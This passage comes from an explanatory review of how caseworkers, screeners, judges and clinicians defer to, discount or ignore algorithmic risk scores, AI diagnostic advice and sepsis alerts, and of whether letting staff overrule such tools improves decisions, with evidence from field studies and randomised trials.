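- 49 temporary screeners made up the rest, and handled about a quarter of the reports.

Junior screeners followed the score a little more closely than senior screeners. After adjusting for the details of the case, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior screener would screen a report in, compared with 0.8 points for a senior screener. Senior screeners were also more likely to screen a report in at every score. At a score of 13, which was about average, the estimated gap was roughly 6 percentage points.

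Junior staff coped just as well as senior staff when a fault displayed wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the displayed and correct scores for 14,475 reports. Among reports without a flag, staff screened in a larger share of those whose displayed score was too low than of those correctly showing the same score. The difference was 13.8 percentage points for seniors, 14.8 for juniors and 14.0 for temporary staff, and the variation between the groups is well within chance.

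When a report's score is too high, the report is lower-risk than others with the same displayed score, so well-informed staff should investigate it less often. Staff did, but only by about 4 points. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, and that staff may care more about not missing a child in danger than about avoiding an unnecessary visit.

Experience may have helped with flagged reports. Supervisors approved fewer investigations on inflated scores when a senior screener had handled the report, perhaps because seniors argued their case better, but the difference between senior and junior screeners was not reliable. The juniors in this study also worked beside colleagues who remembered doing the job without the tool. An office where nobody remembers that might do worse, but the study's data, from 2016 to 2019, can't show whether it would.

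### Doctors and planted errors

Experiments with clinicians have produced much bleaker results. In the best-known, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

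When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong.

The drop is measured from right advice to wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of it could come from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. Other studies include an unaided baseline and still find harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. On errors of omission, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents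 Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work on older software that marks suspicious areas on scans. When the software's prompts were wrong, readers missed cancers that they had found unaided.

Language models pose a somewhat different problem, because they supply a fluent argument along with the answer. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of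 the six cases.

Reviewers scored the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given advice without the planted errors averaged 84.9 percent, and those given advice with them averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points overall and 18 points for the top-choice diagnosis alone.

The harm per error was probably larger than that. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, so if the errors did no damage elsewhere, the loss on the three bad cases was around 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. Spread over those who did, 28 points becomes 40. (This is rough arithmetic on averages, and would be off if the people who consulted the model were weaker or stronger diagnosticians than the rest.)

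In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in three. Every physician received the errors, so the trial can't measure how much they lowered scores. But physicians who also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't see them, so at least some of the mistakes made without the cues were avoidable.

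### Errors nobody planted

Errors planted by researchers may be more or less convincing than those a model makes on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors the model made itself. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. By the paper's figures, the system was wrong on about one question in eight.

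The advice raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing it, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician switched to a wrong answer.

The citations made a large difference. Physicians who thought no source supported the system's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. Physicians who had been wrong themselves were also much more likely to accept correct advice when they thought a source supported it (77 percent against 34 percent), so a rule of distrusting well-sourced answers would have lost much of the benefit.

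This does not prove that citations cause the surrender, because the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already half persuaded by an answer may be more likely to see support for it. Other work also suggests that showing the basis for a system's advice does little to protect staff from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

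### Advice that fits what staff already believe

Deference may also depend on whom the advice is about. In selective adherence, people follow advice when it matches a prior belief or stereotype and set it aside when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this, and for general deference to algorithms, in experiments published in 2022.

Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background and found the same result. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no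 significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then used the same design with Dutch civil servants and found neither general deference nor selective adherence. The timing may explain the lack of selective adherence. The Netherlands had just been through the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's use of an algorithm had helped to single out families with foreign backgrounds as suspected fraudsters, so civil servants had good reason to be wary.

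In these experiments, "no automation bias" means only that people did not defer to an algorithm *more than to a human expert*. They could still have followed bad advice from both. The medical studies mostly measure the harm done by wrong advice without varying its source. One exception, by Gaube and colleagues, appears in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. People wrote all the advice, the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI, and wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever the label. The two literatures therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, because bad advice can mislead people even when the machine has no special authority over them.

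In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen later tested the role of police officers' professional intuition rather than stereotypes. They gave 124 Dutch officers scenarios such as a burglary and a stabbing, in which a mock AI system predicted the offender's escape route and recommended one of two places to go. Officers trusted and followed the recommendation when it agreed with their own judgement. Explaining the recommendation made no difference to their trust.

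Officers like these would catch many of a system's errors, but only those that conflict with their intuition. When wrong advice matches an officer's own mistaken belief, the officer will take it as confirmation. An overall correction rate can hide this. Suppose a system wrongly rates 100 people in each of two groups as high-risk, and staff correct 60 of the errors in one group and 30 in the other. The overall correction rate is 45 percent, but 70 people in the second group are left with a wrong rating, compared with 40 in the first.

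Real decisions in Allegheny provide a partial test of selective adherence. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no evidence that staff there responded to the score differently when a report involved a Black child. A fuller test would compare how well staff corrected errors for Black and white children, but the study had too few miscalculated scores for that comparison.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

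The main studies differ in so many ways that their results were never likely to match.

| Setting | Who decided | How often the advice was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, simulated AI (2023) | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | Correct ratings 37 to 60 points lower with wrong advice |
| Written cases, GPT-4o (2025) | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Scores 14 points lower across all cases |
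| Dermatology questions, model's own errors (2026) | 46 physicians | About 1 question in 8 | Gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 conflicts |
| Child protection reports, AFST fault (2016–17) | Call screeners and supervisors | 78% of scores, mostly by a little; 4% of flags shown | No blind following of low scores; slight pull from false flags |

Access to other information probably explains much of the difference between the Allegheny screeners and the radiologists. A screener had the caller's account and the family's full records, which contained the facts the score had left out. The radiologists had the image and their own skill. This may also be why experience mattered for the radiologists but, as far as anyone can tell, not for the screeners. Learning to read a difficult mammogram without help takes years, while a new screener can open a file and count the earlier reports. *Cognitive reshaping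 and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

The kind of judgement differs too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while studies of people rejecting algorithms mostly involve forecasts of what someone will do. Call screening is closer to forecasting, where every forecaster makes mistakes and staff may see little reason to prefer the algorithm's forecasts.

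Planted errors are also far more common than most real ones, so experiments overstate the total damage. If wrong advice lowers performance by 28 points on each case it affects, it lowers the average by 14 points when half the advice is wrong, but by only 1.4 points when one recommendation in twenty is. Each error could do more damage in practice, however, because a doctor who has seen fifty sound recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one. An experiment with six cases cannot reproduce that effect. The Dratsch study partly allowed for it by starting with ten mammograms for which the advice was correct.

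The most obvious difference between laboratory studies and real work is the stakes. Real stakes may make staff check advice more carefully, but staff, unlike laboratory volunteers, can also be blamed for a bad outcome, and following advice can protect them from that blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed if a decision backed by the algorithm went wrong.

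Judges in Maryland also seem to have resisted some errors more than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues of sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated by hand. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient for a violent offence but to discount those that were too harsh. Allegheny's screeners resisted errors that understated risk but let through more of those that overstated it. Field staff are therefore not simply better than laboratory subjects at resisting bad advice, and which errors they resist seems to vary with the job.

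People in a trial also know that someone is watching. This could make them more careful than usual, or lead them to use the AI more because the researchers are plainly interested in it. Written cases make a trial even less realistic, because someone has already selected the facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static text, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still gathering information when the advice appears.

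*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, whose researchers checked whether physicians were adopting a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could hardly tell apart the clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if physicians had paid the chatbot little attention, and the comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

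Staff inattention to the score may also explain some of Allegheny's good result. Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that each point of score changes a senior screener's chance of investigating by 0.8 percentage points, so an error of five points would shift it by only about 4 percentage points. A score with so little influence can't do much harm when it is wrong or much good when it is right. The flag had more influence, and there were signs that it led staff to make wrong decisions.

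## Why do staff discount or ignore scores?

Discounting scores seems to be common. *Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a small study of children's services, found that more than a third of practitioners ignored their tool and very few deferred to it. Case records rarely show when staff discount a score, so researchers have had to record staff or sit beside them at work to find out why they do it.

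### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

In Douglas County, Colorado, small teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. When the county introduced a risk tool, it randomly assigned some teams to see the score and let researchers film the meetings. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports.

The tool predicts the same outcome as the AFST on the same scale of 1 to 20, using 460 predictors. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and children who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance. The tool uses no information from the new report. Teams read the family's history and then the report, discussed both, and reached a provisional decision before opening the score.

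By then the team had a view to defend. When the score matched it, they said something like "makes sense" and went on to the next report. The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning a matching score.

Staff found mid-range scores of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for every score, which staff could have used to interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score itself. No team chose a removal rate above which it would investigate, though teams could have done so.

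When a score contradicted the team, staff usually looked for a fault in the tool and left the decision alone. They had three main objections:

- **Too much history.** Staff thought a family with a long record would score high however minor the new report was, and a family with no record would score low however serious it was. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns.
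- **Too much weight on particular facts.** Staff suspected that alcohol, for instance, drove scores up whether or not a parent's drinking endangered the child.
- **No context.** Staff knew whether the caller was in the middle of a custody fight, which parent the child slept at, and whether a social worker was already visiting.

Some of this was guesswork. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to produce a high score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. The objections also apply equally to scores that staff accepted, since a low score on a report the team wants to close takes no account of the report either. It is reasonable to focus on disagreements, where scrutiny might change a decision, but in these cases staff scrutinized the score almost exclusively.

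The score changed two of the 207 decisions, both towards investigation. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse made a caseworker uneasy about closing it, and the team asked colleagues who were already reviewing the family to include the new concerns. Some of the 207 reports went to teams without access to the score, so the share of decisions changed among teams that had access is somewhat higher than two in 207.

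Wildeman and colleagues also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant association (β = −0.02, p = 0.72). The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.04. For a ten-point difference in score, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 60 percent in the odds of investigation to a rise of nearly 80 percent.

The lack of a clear association between scores and investigations is surprising even if staff ignored the scores. If caseworkers had been judging what the score measures, they would have investigated high-scoring reports more often without looking at the score. This suggests that the teams were judging something else, probably how serious the new allegation was.

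Resistance doesn't explain much of the discounting in Douglas County. None of the staff seemed hostile to the tool, and they opened the scores as instructed. They had received three hours of training, though some admitted they had not read the materials. The study covers one county soon after the launch, staff knew researchers were filming them, and the county has since updated the tool.

### Guessing how the model works

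The Douglas teams sometimes bet on what a score would be before opening it. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, and found that the screeners played the same game. The county publishes detailed documents about the AFST, but it deliberately told its own staff little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most of them had used the tool for years and knew very little about how it worked.

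So screeners experimented with the model. To see how much one relative's records mattered, they could run the score without that person, then add them, run it again and compare. They also discussed odd-looking scores with colleagues in the open-plan office. Over time they formed beliefs about the model, many of them right. They thought that repeated reports on a family raised the score, and that younger children scored higher, which was broadly true.

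But they also believed that more people in a household always meant a higher score. Extra parents and alleged perpetrators did raise it, but extra children lowered it. Some staff thought the model still used welfare benefit records, which the county had dropped in 2018. One screener told the researchers that the type of allegation made no difference, then added new allegations to a case and watched the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing in the case appeared to have changed.

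These beliefs affected how much weight staff gave to a score. In a custody dispute, parents may repeatedly report each other, and a screener who thinks these reports are inflating the score will give it less weight. That is sensible if the screener is right, but if something else produced the high score, the screener has dismissed a real warning. Staff couldn't tell which had happened because the screen didn't show what had produced the score. Several said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew what went into it.

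Allegheny's staff also generally disregarded scores from about 10 to 14. Supervisors and some screeners used the score when they were unsure about a case, but a middling score left them just as unsure.

Staff accounts of ignoring scores aren't always reliable. One screener said that the AFST had never changed their recommendation. A researcher then watched the same screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a score that was high, but not high enough to set a default. Other staff admitted that they sometimes accepted a high-risk default against their own judgement because they knew that the county's analysts monitored overrides.

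### Morning and afternoon sessions

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) is a much larger study of another county in the western United States, which launched a similar tool in December 2021. A fault in the county's case management system hid the score from screening teams in afternoon sessions but not in morning ones, and the study uses this as a natural experiment. The data include about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report, although the main analyses use far fewer.

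They conclude that the score made teams investigate fewer low-risk reports, did not affect high-risk ones, and lost influence over time. Rhema Vaithianathan helped to build the AFST and works at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland, which develops such tools and worked with Douglas County on the county's tool. Her involvement is a reason to check the results carefully, though small and fading effects do little to promote such tools.

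The paper contradicts itself about low-risk reports. One passage attributes the overall effect to more investigations of them, while the abstract and discussion section report fewer. The tables offer qualified support for "fewer". When teams used the score, the share of low-risk reports they screened in was about 9 percentage points lower, but team leaders chose when to use it, so those reports may have differed from the rest.

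An analysis in the appendix avoids this problem by asking only whether the score was available. Adding up the coefficients in its most detailed model gives these estimates:

| Risk category | Change in screen-in rate when the score was available, in points |
|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 |
| Low | −4.0 |
| Medium | −2.2 |
| High | +4.8 |
| Very high | +1.6 |

The fall for very-low-risk reports could be due to chance, but the 8.5-point contrast between high-risk and very-low-risk reports probably isn't. That contrast is hard to reconcile with the claim that the score made no difference to high-risk reports. If the estimates are sound, teams shifted their attention modestly in the direction the tool was meant to encourage.

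The study's estimated effects may not be sound. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. This gap is larger than any of the estimated effects. To work out how much of it the tool caused, the researchers would need to know the gap before the launch, but unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling morning and afternoon sessions apart in that period. Their abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time, but they say in their discussion of limitations that the timestamps made such a design impossible.

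The decline in the score's influence is also uncertain, because the tables give no separate estimates for earlier and later months. Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams consulted the score more often over time. If its influence fell while its use rose, staff may have been opening it as a formality, or they may have learned to predict it.

The software colours each score by risk category, from green to red. Reports just inside the red category were more likely to be screened in than reports just below it, but most of the other boundaries made no difference. This fits what the Douglas caseworkers said about extreme scores.

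### The arithmetic of alerts

Clinicians may also ignore a tool because most alerts for a rare condition will be false, even if the tool is fairly accurate.

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. The tool has a sensitivity of 80 percent, so it flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90 percent, so it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 980 patients, or 98 people. Staff receive 114 alerts, and about one in seven is right.

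In general, if q is the share of patients who have the condition, s the sensitivity and f the share of healthy patients flagged by mistake, the share of alerts that are right is

sq / (sq + f(1 − q))

Because so many patients don't have sepsis, the false-alarm rate affects the share of alerts that are correct much more than the share of cases caught does. If the tool caught all 20 cases, still only about one in six alerts would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead would raise that to one in four. Without either change, two-thirds of the alerts would be correct on a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients had sepsis.

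An alert that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the example, an alert raises a patient's chance of having sepsis from 2 percent to 14 percent, while patients without an alert have a chance of about 0.5 percent. That increase is enough to justify a quick check, but not a course of antibiotics. But suppose staff have already spotted 12 of the 16 flagged cases. Then only four of the 114 alerts, or about one in 28, flag a case they had missed. A nurse who has checked 20 alerts in a row and learned nothing has some reason to skip the next one, and can miss one of those four cases by doing so.

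Figures from working hospitals are similar or worse. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged visits involved sepsis. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Hospitals would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

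Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the share that were correct would stay low. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled muting in one regional health system and found that the tool then did little better than chance at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Early false alarms probably silenced later alerts, closer to the time when patients became ill.

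### How clinicians respond to sepsis alerts

Staff at one large American health system acknowledged only 13 percent of their sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary citing earlier work. Clinicians may have read some of the other alerts without clicking on them.

Surveys and interviews help explain such a low figure. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey at a Pennsylvania hospital where a sepsis alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 trainee doctors who knew of the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among trainees with complaints about the hospital's sepsis tools, three-quarters said the alerts appeared for patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and more than two-thirds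 said they appeared for patients already receiving treatment. Only 14 percent of the hospital's trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alerts may have been more likely to respond.

The design of the hospital's alert made the problem worse. Doctors could suppress the alert for a while by recording why the patient did not need treatment, but the screen did not show this option, and 45 percent of those who were familiar with the alert did not know they could suppress it. Doctors who dismissed the alert to save time saw it again the next time they opened the chart.

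In Khan and Schnipper (2026), *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians at a Boston hospital said that sepsis alerts were rarely accurate and rarely gave them new information. Yet they also thought that alerts for dangerous conditions should catch nearly every case, even if that meant false alarms like the ones they complained about.

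People who approve and maintain the alerts also told Khan and Schnipper that they strongly preferred too many alerts to too few, because they feared that a clinician would miss something and the hospital would face a safety incident or a citation from its accreditor. One considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20 percent of the time. The people who choose the threshold are therefore protecting themselves against missed cases, while clinicians have to deal with the false alarms.

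Staff complaints that alerts add no new information were well founded for some older systems. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI*, a 2024 review, quotes a hospital employee who found that a supposedly predictive tool flagged patients only once they had met the criteria for severe sepsis. According to the 2026 commentary, the reported accuracy of the first version of the Epic model fell from 87 percent to 53 percent when researchers counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors do when they suspect a serious infection.

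The second version seems to be better in this respect. Wong and colleagues found that it performed nearly as well when they counted only the predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a related blood test. Its correct early flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system. Staff who learned to ignore an older alert may therefore now be ignoring a more useful one. The Pennsylvania survey dates from 2022 and the Boston interviews from 2023 and 2024, so neither can show whether attitudes have since improved.

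Ignoring sepsis alerts can delay treatment. *Harnessing artificial intelligence in sepsis care*, a 2025 review, reports that patients received antibiotics 1.8 hours sooner on average when physicians confirmed an alert within three hours. Doctors probably confirm the clearest cases fastest, so the alert may explain only part of the difference. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. With a machine-learning alert, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent under usual care.

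*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, another 2025 review, found that clinicians valued predictions when a patient's data was unclear and when the alert suggested a specific action.

### Radiologists and unexplained results

A false alarm is easier to dismiss than a result that might be right. For example, when radiologists have already read an image and an AI tool gives a different answer without a reason, they can't tell from the result alone whether the tool has found something they missed or made a mistake.

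Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed this in a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. They followed radiologists in three departments who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone maturity. They conducted 33 interviews and 500 hours of observation, according to the review *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*.

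In all three departments, the AI tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first reading, which made the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly took the results into account in their final judgements. They tested each result against their own reading until they could make sense of the difference. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and mostly left the AI results out of their diagnoses.

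The review describes all three tools as highly accurate, so poor accuracy doesn't account for the difference. It concludes that clinicians need some explanation before they will engage with a tool, but that an explanation alone doesn't ensure they will. Checking a result also takes time, and a radiologist with a long queue of scans may reasonably decide that an unexplained answer isn't worth checking.

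Human experts can be opaque too. A senior radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance without being able to say how, and other doctors rely on that judgement every day. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a 2026 paper on clinical reasoning, accepts that opacity but argues that a colleague is still different from an algorithm, partly because doctors can question a colleague and hold them accountable. Allegheny's screeners lacked a similar way to challenge scores. When they sent comments about scores that looked wrong, the replies, if any came, tended to explain why the score was right.

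### When discounting is reasonable

A score is worth considering if it adds information that staff have not already taken into account and that could change what they do. By that standard, some staff objections are stronger than others.

The complaint that a score leaves out the current allegation is true of the Douglas tool and partly true of the AFST, which includes only broad categories of allegation. But it is a reason to adjust the score, and seldom a reason to throw it away. Take two children in Douglas County, one with a score of 20 and a 35 percent chance of removal, the other with a score of 8 and a chance of at most 5 percent. Suppose each is the subject of a mild report, of a kind three times as common among children who will stay at home as among those who will later be removed. The odds for both children then fall to a third of what they were. The first child's chance of removal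 drops to about 15 percent and the second's to less than 2 percent. The mild report makes both children safer bets, but a large difference between them remains. (This assumes that a mild report is equally reassuring at every score.)

Staff also say that a score repeats history they already know. A doctor who has started antibiotics can safely ignore an alert about the same infection, but a caseworker who has just looked through a thick file has less reason to ignore a score. The Douglas teams spent an average of three minutes on a family's history, and nobody can weigh 460 predictors in that time. The score may still summarise a familiar file better than a quick reading does.

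The most serious objection is that the models don't predict what staff have to decide. Call screeners must judge whether a report meets the legal standard for investigation, which depends largely on whether the child is in danger now. The models predict whether the child will be removed from home within the next two years. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that these are different questions, and *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports the same complaint from staff at two county agencies. An Allegheny screener added that only the agency can remove children, so its involvement makes the predicted outcome more likely.

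Haim and Vaithianathan answer that their county's tool predicted removals better than the teams' screening decisions did, and that staff are therefore wrong to ignore it when the new report adds little. But staff were not trying to predict removals, an objection that Stapleton and colleagues also raised about the AFST. Trials have begun to test the separate question of whether children are better off when staff follow such scores. Still, long-term risk is relevant to some decisions. For example, a screener with two borderline reports and time to pursue only one could sensibly use it to choose between them.

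Ignoring mid-range scores is often reasonable because they seldom help staff decide what to do with a doubtful report. A team that would investigate at a score of 20 and close the case at 1 may still be undecided at 12, even though a 12 suggests that the child is at much lower risk than one who scores 20.

Objections to a score are most convincing when they concern the case at hand. Allegheny staff once overrode a high score after noticing that it was partly based on the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They could check that fact, and it gave them no reason to distrust the next family's score. The general complaint that the model relies too much on history is less convincing, because a team can use it against any high score it dislikes.

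## Do decisions improve when staff can overrule the system?

A score can improve decisions even if staff overrule it badly. Researchers test whether the score helps by comparing staff who have it with staff who don't. Testing whether discretion helps requires comparing the decisions of staff who have the score with decisions based on the score alone. This second comparison is harder to make because agencies rarely automate decisions fully and the law often forbids it. Staff with the score must do better in both comparisons to show complementarity, which means that human and algorithm together decide better than either alone.

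The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials in child protection. They are fairly reliable on the effect of the score, but much less so on the effect of letting staff overrule it.

### A trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,681 children that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers went through new reports of maltreatment and decided which families an investigator should visit. They chose about 30 percent. When a household first came up, a computer randomly assigned its score to be shown or hidden, and that assignment held for any later reports.

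The tool closely resembled the AFST. It used the family's history but nothing from the new report. A child's chance of removal was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records so that they weren't judging an agency by its own later decisions. Their harm index averages six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. They started counting 30 days after the first report because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit.

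| Outcome | Children whose score was hidden | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Drug-related visits per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
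| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

(The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool did nothing.)

An earlier version of the paper estimated a 29 percent fall in injury admissions. The current estimate is 21 percent, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The most striking result, for the worst 1 percent, amounts to about 20 children, and the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance.

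The overall result still deserves to be taken seriously. Every component of the index moved in the same direction. For 11 percent of the children whose score should have been visible, workers tried to open it but a temporary fault stopped them, and those children fared about as well as the ones whose score was hidden on purpose. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, also ran the random assignment, but its developers had no access to the hospital records.

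Repeat reports and removals did not change significantly. Repeat reports fell by an estimated 5 percent overall. Because the trial was small, it had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals. Grimon and Mills argue that repeat reports are a noisy measure of harm. They point out that reports from the police, which tend to be reliable, fell by 12.5 percent, while reports from educators rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, so their explanation of why the two measures differ is only a reasonable guess.

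### The same number of investigations, for different children

Oddly, the Colorado teams did not follow the score. They investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores. A child's score had almost no relationship to the chance of an investigation, whether or not the teams could see the score.

Teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate. Random assignment made the two groups of children equally at risk to begin with, so Grimon and Mills could compare those whom teams decided not to investigate. These children later had 0.06 standard deviations less harm if the team had seen the score, though the difference is only marginally significant. No investigator had visited them, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at judging which children they could safely leave alone, although some of these families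 did get other help, such as voluntary services. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not.

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that investigations prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child when teams had the score. If the children left alone were 0.06 standard deviations safer, the smaller group sent for investigation must have been about 0.14 more at risk than the children whom teams picked without the score. Yet they ended up with slightly less harm than those children. An effect of 0.17 is large, given that the gap in harm between children who went into foster care and those who didn't was only 0.46. Better-targeted investigations might achieve that much, but the true effect could easily be smaller than the estimate.

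The clearest example is the children who scored 20. Among those whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the score, and about 0.1 above it when they had the score.

The concurrence rate, the share of cases in which staff follow the system's recommendation, can stay the same even when decisions improve. For example, suppose ten children have a score of 20, three of them are in serious danger, and a team can investigate only three. Without the score, the team finds one of the three in danger, and with the score it finds all three. If a score of 20 counts as a recommendation to investigate, there are three acceptances and seven overrides both times.

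Grimon and Mills propose that the score helped staff, even when they didn't follow it, by freeing their attention. It condensed a long family history, so the team could spend less effort on old records and more on the new report, which the score didn't take into account. The teams' notes give this some support. When the score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated reports, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

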